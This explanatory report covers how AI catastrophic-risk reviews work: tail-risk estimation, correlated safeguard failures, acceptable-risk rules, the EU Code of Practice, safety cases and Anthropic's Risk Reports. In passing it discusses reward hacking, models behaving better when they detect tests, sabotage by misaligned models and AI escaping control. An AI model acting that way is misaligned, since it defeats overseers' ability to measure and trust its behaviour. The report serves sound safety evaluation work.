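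Researchers, mostly at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that Claude models would respond to a request with a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest such probability for any single request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000.

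If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only 1 request in *n* exceeds, they found that it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the small set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in a million chance of working, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The value of −ln *Q* has dropped by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it drops by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Someone who tried the first 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen no failures, and so no sign of the trend.

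Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72 percent of their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word from the instructions, the average error was about 1.5-fold.

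A harmful answer can be likely over many requests even when no single request is very risky. If a million requests each independently have a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests. Going from 1,000 tests to the billions of requests that popular models receive each day would require extrapolating at least a million-fold. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, so the experiments included no attackers who changed their approach after a refusal. This method therefore predicts the effects of heavier use better than the effects of more skilled misuse.

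A later method, described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and then corrects for the difference in likelihood. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers per request.

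When a model called Olmo-3-7B was given 313 harmful requests, its most likely answer was harmful in only 0.3 percent of cases. But when researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 17.9 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the single-answer figure was 1.6 percent, so a tester who used one answer per request would have rated them equally safe. With 10,000 answers per request, the figures were 74 percent for Llama and 64 percent for Qwen. Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one request doesn't reliably predict the results for a whole class of requests. All three were small open models. The method needs access to a model's weights, so most outside assessors couldn't use it on a commercial system without the developer's help.

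OpenAI has tried using real conversations instead of test requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took people's conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and, after release, compared these predicted rates with the actual ones. Using real conversations also makes a model less likely to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, ordinary tests will make it look safer than it is.

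The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the trainers intended). When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. But on the main statistical test for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one.

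Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003 percent of conversations. That is the upper limit the rule of three gives when 100,000 conversations contain no misbehaviour. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. The study left out business customers and people who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues say that stress tests remain crucial for tail risks. Their method is useful for everyday misbehaviour, but a reviewer will learn little from it about one skilled attacker among a hundred million users.

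*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, to estimate how often a model writes an absurdly long answer, a tester can keep the requests that led to the longest tenth of answers, generate similar requests, and repeat. If the answers reach the absurd length after four rounds, the probability is about 1 in 10,000. The method can work with as few as 200 tests and no access to the model's weights. So far the researchers have measured only overlong and repetitive answers. Their requests are artificial, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

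### Safeguards that fail together

Developers generally use several layers of safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry group's paper on biological misuse. They don't expect any one layer to stop everything. If a request gets past the model's training, a filter may still catch the answer.

Multiplying the failure rates of the layers can make a system look much safer than it is if the layers tend to fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if the layers always fail under the same conditions, in which case ten layers protect no better than one.

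Even a small overlap in what causes two layers of safeguards to fail makes it much more likely that both fail together. Suppose each layer fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both, that shared cause alone makes both fail 1 time in 1,000. The other failures coincide about 1 time in 12,000 (0.009 × 0.009), which brings the total to about 1 in 925. Adding a third layer with the same weakness lowers the rate only to about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth of failures would help much more, lowering the rate to about 1 in 5,000 with just two layers.

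Layers can share a cause of failure for ordinary reasons. If the same list of harmful topics guides both the model's training and the filter, a topic missing from the list may get past both. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe, mainly training methods, against seven conditions in which they might fail. One condition is a sudden jump in AI abilities, and another is that developers won't accept the trade-offs safety requires. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though not all. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much the failures of real filters and real training overlap.

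Reviewers can measure some of the overlap by testing the whole system instead of each layer separately. In the two-layer example, 10,000 tests would produce about 11 joint failures, compared with one if the layers were independent. Measuring the overlap gets harder as joint failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli made the same point about aircraft software, where the required failure rates are so low that engineers can't run enough tests to find out whether separately written versions of a program fail independently.

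### Estimating how many catastrophes safeguards prevent

A defender of mitigation-focused reviews could say that experts can directly estimate how much a set of safeguards lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so safeguards don't have to be judged by failure rates. The best-known attempt is a 2025 study of biological risk, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

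The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first with no conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. The experts' median answers are below.

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 | Expected deaths, at 100,000 per epidemic |
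|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

By these figures, the safeguards remove about 90% of the increase in risk, and the remaining 10% amounts to at least 100 expected deaths a year. A reviewer could compare the last row with a limit on acceptable risk, but couldn't do that with a filter's failure rate alone. The study therefore shows that people can get a usable answer to the outcome question about safeguards, at least for AI as a whole.

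The answer doesn't show how much any one developer's safeguards would help. The package combined protections against misuse of the models with a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders, and the screening may account for most of the expected benefit. The experts were also judging a hypothetical package that everybody had adopted, and nobody measured how well it would work in practice.

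The panel's other predictions give reasons both to trust and to doubt it. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated how well novices would do with language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All the novices had the internet, and some also had language models. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of those with language models to finish three core tasks, but only 5.2 percent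 did, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference of about one person. A trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that later models are harmless.

After the forecasters saw the result, their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The middle half of the original estimates had run from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues also asked how the estimates would change if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median would then rise to 0.7 percent. Reviewers could collect answers like these before a test and so agree on what each result would imply for the risk of catastrophe.

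Surveys that ask whether safeguards work, but not how well, are less useful for this purpose. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk, including weapons and failures of critical services (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). Depending on the risk, 51 to 84 percent agreed that filtering requests and answers would effectively reduce it. Agreement was higher for reporting incidents and sharing security information (70 to 91 percent) and for independent audits before release (62 to 87 percent). At least 91 percent considered each measure technically feasible.

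An expert who agrees that filters are effective could believe that they remove half of the risk or 99.9 percent of it, and a dangerous system may need the larger reduction. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. The researchers acknowledge that too few people from industry took part (7.9 percent of the sample), and they call for evidence on how effective the measures are. The survey is a reasonable guide to which measures should be tested first.

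### When the model's weights are public

All these results apply to a system whose safeguards stay in place. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep its filters on, watch for misuse and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Angell and colleagues could make unsafe versions of the models they studied because the weights were public.

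A reviewer deciding whether to allow publication should therefore give little credit to safeguards that users can remove, and the residual risk may be close to the inherent risk. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives more lasting protection, although someone with the right data and skills could teach it to the model later. The biological study's 0.4 percent estimate doesn't apply to published models, because the safeguards in that scenario included a requirement to keep frontier models' weights private.

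Publishing a model's weights also means the developer can no longer fix a weakness in every copy. If attackers find a serious weakness in a hosted model once every five years and the developer takes a week to fix it, the model is exposed about 0.4 percent of the time. If the same weakness is in a published model, the developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who kept the old copy can go on using it. One option in the survey is to expand access in stages through the developer's servers before publishing the weights. This gives the developer time to find weaknesses while it can still withdraw the model, but a clean record during those stages is evidence only about the model with its safeguards on.

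## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Two reviewers who agree on how likely a catastrophe is can still disagree about releasing the system if they use different rules for acceptable risk. For example, they might disagree about the invented Systems A and B. After safeguards, System A has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people, and System B has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an event.

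Suppose nobody knows how to build better safeguards, each system brings benefits worth $500 million a year, and the reviewers value preventing a death at $10 million. They set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Another company already sells a system much like B.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible safeguards | Pass | Pass |
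| As low as reasonably practicable | Pass | Pass, unless the rule includes an upper limit |
| Fixed risk threshold | Pass | Fail |
| Cost-benefit | Pass | Pass |
| Marginal risk | Pass | Pass, if nearly all misusers would otherwise use the rival system |

### Safeguards as good as possible

Pollution regulators often require factories to use the "best available technology", and reviewers could hold AI developers to the same rule. A system would pass if its safeguards were the best currently available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists this rule among the ways organisations decide what risk to accept.

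Reviewers can apply this rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the rule gets stricter as safeguards improve. But because the rule doesn't depend on likelihood, System B passes, and a system with a 1 in 2 chance of killing 10,000 people would also pass if its developer had installed every known safeguard.

Under a more flexible rule, developers must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler and colleagues trace this rule to Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A developer may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If a safeguard would prevent *d* expected deaths a year and preventing one death is worth *v*, the developer must install it unless its yearly cost is more than *G* × *v* × *d*. The factor *G* is greater than 1, so developers must install some safeguards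 even when the cost is greater than the benefit.

Suppose *G* is 3 and a new safeguard would halve the remaining risk. In System A it would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, so the developer must install it if it costs up to $1.5 million a year. In System B it would prevent five expected deaths a year, so the limit rises to $150 million a year. ALARP therefore takes likelihood into account. But if the safeguard cost $200 million a year, the developer could sell System B without it, with ten expected deaths a year.

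Many industries close this gap by adding two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them, and risks below the lower limit need no further reduction. With limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, System A would fall between them, where ALARP applies, and System B would fail. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it makes companies too cautious and holds back innovation.

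### A fixed limit

Reviewers using a risk threshold compare the residual chance with a number chosen in advance. The limit of 1 in 10,000 used here is not unusually strict. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British authorities treated the transport of dangerous goods as unacceptable if it carried that chance of an accident killing 1,000 people. Swiss authorities set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, which System A would exceed by a factor of 10,000. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries instead of working them out.

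A single limit for "more than 1,000 deaths" treats 1,001 deaths and 10 million alike. Regulators can avoid this by lowering the permitted chance as the number of deaths rises. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is 1 in 100,000 for an event that kills 10,000 people, and System A only just passes. Regulators can instead lower the limit with the square of the number of deaths, to reflect society's particular aversion to large disasters. The limit for the same event is then 1 in a million, and System A fails.

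*CENTRY* (2026) instead proposes a "risk budget", which limits the expected harm from each component of an AI system. If the budget for the whole system were one expected death a year, System A would use a tenth of it and System B would use ten times it. A system with a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people would use the same amount as one certain to kill one person, so this budget gives large disasters no extra weight.

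A limit also has to specify what it covers. Many systems that each pass can together pose a large risk, as they can with a cut-off for tiny probabilities. American regulators of rocket launches used to limit the risk from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers usually decide on each risk separately and often don't explain how they would judge the total.

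The period over which reviewers count harm also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months for AI, to fit the business year, but point out that a biological weapon could take several years to develop. If reviewers counted only harm within 12 months of release, they would miss an attack that came in the third year.

Somebody also has to set the threshold for acceptable risk. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard. AI developers mostly do both themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25 percent on stating its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

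### Weighing harm against benefit

In a simple cost-benefit test, a system passes if its benefits are worth more than its expected harm. System A's expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year, or $1 million, and System B's is ten deaths a year, or $100 million. Both systems pass, because these amounts are well below the $500 million in benefits. Without safeguards, System B would fail, because its expected harm would be $1 billion.

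If expected harm is the right standard, this rule gives System B's small risk of catastrophe exactly the right weight. But whether System B passes depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. It would fail if that chance were above 1 in 200 per year, only five times the figure assumed here, and experts' estimates of such chances often differ by much more than a factor of five.

The result also depends on the standard. If the badness of an event that kills *n* people is *n*^1.1, System B's expected harm rises to about $250 million and the system still passes. With *n*^1.3, the expected harm is nearly $1.6 billion and the system fails.

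A careful analyst would also compare the release with alternatives. Suppose a new safeguard would remove 90 percent of System B's remaining risk for $30 million a year. The safeguard would prevent harm worth $90 million, so releasing System B without it would be a mistake, even though the benefits would still exceed the harm. Used this way, cost-benefit analysis resembles ALARP with *G* equal to 1.

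Few regulators seem to have set their limits through systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators are an exception. They used the revenues of aviation companies to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this revenue-based method would work for AI, because a scientific advance may be worth far more than the revenue it brings the developer. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to AI, because uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify.

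Developers can also bias the result by measuring benefits and harms against different baselines. If customers could get most of System B's $500 million a year in benefits from a rival product, releasing System B might add only $50 million a year. A developer that counts the full $500 million but excludes harm the rival product would have caused anyway is measuring benefits against having no AI and harms against the current market.

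### Risk compared with what is already available

Marginal risk is the chance of a catastrophe if the developer releases the system, minus the chance if it doesn't. For an existing danger such as cyberattacks, this is often a sensible measure, since a developer isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths means far more additional deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

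A baseline that includes other AI systems creates a problem. If everyone who would misuse System B could use the rival system just as easily, releasing System B adds almost nothing to the risk, so it passes. The rival's developer could make the same argument about System B, and each company could then use the other's product to justify its own, even though neither product would meet the fixed limit.

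Even on its own terms, this argument works only if nearly all the misusers could switch. If 80 percent of them would otherwise have used the rival system, System B still adds a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The share would have to be 90 percent to bring the added chance down to 1 in 10,000.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that misusers would switch so readily. Misusers may not know that the other system can help them, or may find it harder to use. They could also combine two systems with different strengths. A developer making this argument must judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, and companies already find it difficult to assess their own.

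The argument from marginal risk is even weaker for accidents. Bad medical advice harms more people if more people receive it, whatever other companies sell. If two systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that marginal risk applies differently to loss of control, because there is no non-AI baseline for comparison.

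European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. An AI developer that compares itself with its least careful competitor only has to match the industry's worst practice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues report that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in some way. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

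*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains how total risk can grow while each release looks safe. This can happen when developers use a "post-AI" baseline, comparing each model with the most dangerous models already available, because each release raises the baseline for the next. With a "pre-AI" baseline, they compare every model with the same fixed point, such as the technology of 2023.

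Suppose the total yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 100,000 and each new release is allowed to raise it by a quarter. If every release does so, the eleventh takes the chance above 1 in 10,000 and the twenty-first takes it above 1 in 1,000. Reviewers using a fixed baseline would have refused the eleventh. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison "a slippery slope", particularly for models with public weights.

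The rule may also be easiest to satisfy when the world is most dangerous. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A commenter disagrees, and imagines three developers who are each very likely to cause a disaster. If the first two each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing one, the total risk is already 96 percent, and an equally reckless third developer adds only about 3 percentage points.

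Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From 2 August 2026, according to the overview, the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

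The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which includes the risk of large-scale catastrophe. In Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers promise to specify criteria for accepting risk and to determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must use the answer to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using the model. In Commitment 5, they promise safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. On paper, this review focuses on outcomes, because the safeguards count as adequate only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

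The developers write the criteria, though, so a company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to hold back System B, while one with a limit of 1 in 100 could release it. Much therefore depends on how lax a criterion the Commission will tolerate.

Developers must also leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around the safeguards. A tenfold margin would lower a limit of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which System A would only just meet.

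The Code also includes a feasibility rule. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues think the Code lets developers compare their model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it against theft, but they find it less clear whether developers may do the same for other safeguards.

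### Safety cases

Whatever rule reviewers choose, someone has to show that a system meets it. The developer can do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents in later decades made people doubt that following a list of design rules was enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets that definition, evidence for the argument, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. This matters for rare catastrophes because a lack of evidence then counts against release.

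In one sketch of a safety case, the developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The developer allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. It must also explain why models below the company's capability threshold are safe enough, not just state that its model is below the threshold.

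The objective in the sketch is a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. System A's risk is 100 times too high, and System B's is 10,000 times too high. The objective may also be so strict that no argument about AI could show a system meets it. In the earlier example of an analysis that might be flawed, the possibility of error alone added 1 in 100,000 to the risk.

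Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do. Critics worry that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and check.

In 2026 the debate turned to whether AI researchers were using the method properly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, objects that most AI safety cases start after the model is finished, when the developer tests it and reports that nothing went wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. The York researchers want the case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has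 already made.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a persuasive account of how safety cases should work, but a company with a launch date may still look mainly for evidence that supports the launch. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

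OpenAI made a proposal on safety cases in September 2026. A month earlier, it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The effect of safety cases on rare catastrophes will depend largely on the objective they have to meet. System B could pass if the objective were "the safeguards are the best available", but not if it were "the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000".

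### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the right standard in principle, but that estimates of AI risk aren't yet reliable enough to be the only basis for release decisions. They suggest that a developer first set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to work out how capable an AI system could be before its risk exceeded that threshold. That level of capability becomes the capability threshold, and reviewers rely mainly on tests of whether a system has reached it.

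Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk, and 100 people a year seriously try to cause a catastrophe. The risk without safeguards can then be at most 1 in 1,000 a year, so each attempt can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The developer should set the capability threshold at the level where a model would give each attempt that chance. A model above the threshold would need stronger safeguards.

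Setting a limit on risk has several advantages over choosing a capability threshold by intuition. The developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it has a finished model to sell. It can apply the same limit to biological weapons and cyberattacks, instead of accidentally accepting ten times as much risk from one as from the other. It can also adopt better safeguards as they appear, because the limit doesn't prescribe any particular ones.

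However, the capability threshold still depends on the unreliable estimate. If the developer assumes that 100 people a year will attempt an attack and 1,000 do, the threshold is ten times too lenient, and every model just below it will pass. A developer can check one estimate behind a threshold more thoroughly than a new one for every release, but has to revise it when the number of attackers changes. Koessler and colleagues therefore also want reviewers to compare some releases directly with the risk threshold.

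Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, and they could do so by slightly lowering each quantity in a risk model. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the estimate to different assessors, which makes it harder for any one of them to influence the total. Regulators may still have to make their own estimates.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or answer for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit which harms risk thresholds cover. They think the case for thresholds is strongest where a single event could do enormous damage and no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

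Considering how likely a catastrophe is could make some reviews stricter and others more lenient. Koessler and colleagues warn that a capability threshold based only on whether a catastrophe is possible can be too restrictive, since society may be well defended against the attack that would cause it.

The compromise also lets developers exceed a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions without determining them, so a company could find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the model is very useful or the risk estimate seems doubtful. A developer could release System B for either reason. They suggest, among other remedies, requiring a company that exceeds a risk threshold to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

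## What AI reviews of 2025 and 2026 examined

The first premise of the charge, that reviews centre on mitigations, was largely true of AI companies in 2025. Anthropic has since started rating the risk that remains after its safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back.

Five questions help separate the two kinds of review. Do the reviewers name a catastrophic outcome? Do they say how likely it is, in words or figures? Do they say how much risk remains after the safeguards? Is there a rule for accepting that risk? Did the review stop or delay a release, or could it have?

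The table applies these questions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), and METR's outside check on part of that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It also covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google DeepMind's safety framework as it stood in 2025.

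| Review | Catastrophe named? | Likelihood stated? | Remaining risk stated? | Rule of acceptance | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Abilities well below the threshold, or required safeguards in place | Yes |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Yes | In words | Yes, nothing above "low" | Benefits must justify the risk; no fixed limit | Yes |
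| METR's review | Yes | In words | Yes, "low" | Uses Anthropic's threshold | No |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Yes | Promised | Promised | Risk must be "acceptable"; no figure | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Only as "severe harm" | No | No | Managers find the safety case adequate | Yes |

Only Anthropic's Risk Report and METR's review are finished reviews of particular models. The other documents are promises about how a company will carry out its reviews.

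### How Anthropic changed its rule

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds, or if they were above a threshold but Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and tested the model again. Nobody had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in either case. The hypothetical Systems A and B, which have the same safeguards but differ a hundredfold in risk, could both have passed.

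Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must analyse the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each kind of catastrophe, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. These are the steps of an outcome-focused review. The policy's examples of catastrophic risk are threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, which are far larger than the 50 or so casualties at which California's law starts.

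The reports are published on a schedule, so they don't always come before a release. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. If only its employees use the model, Anthropic has 30 days to do this after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so the model could do weeks of work before anyone outside the company reads an assessment of it.

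Each report must cover at least four dangers. The first two are that a model might help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, or help expert teams develop new ones. The third is sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The fourth is AI that greatly speeds up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. The list has no separate entry for cyberattacks, although the federal government tests mainly for hacking.

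### How low is "low"?

Anthropic started rating the danger of misaligned models before the new policy required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the risk that the models' own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

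Anthropic (2026) says that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the ratings are words such as "low". Suppose a misaligned model could cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. If "low" means a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths are 10,000 a year, but if it means 1 in a million, they are only 10 a year. A reader who wants to compare the risk with a limit, or with the model's benefits, has to guess which probability is closer.

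The reasoning behind the ratings has the same difficulty. In the August report, Anthropic argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests missed, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards don't contain it is 1 in 250. If the phrases mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 percent, it is 1 in 5,000. Both figures could be lower, because Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Both readings are reasonable, but only the second would satisfy a limit of 1 in 1,000.

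Anthropic also disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous requests and answers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it afterwards revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. During those months, a reviewer working from a list of safeguards would have counted the classifiers as in place. A reviewer focused on outcomes would have made the same mistake unless somebody checked that the classifiers were running, because the ratings depended on them too.

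### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, and if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods together used to give a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain each year.

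The speedup in AI progress is hard to measure. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests, put it at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that it had. In its review of the August report, METR said only that it was plausible the mid-July models had already done so.

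METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Faster research may bring dangerous abilities sooner without itself being a catastrophe, so a model can cross a capability threshold while the immediate risk stays small.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. A review of the model alone would have missed the second statement, which is the more important one.

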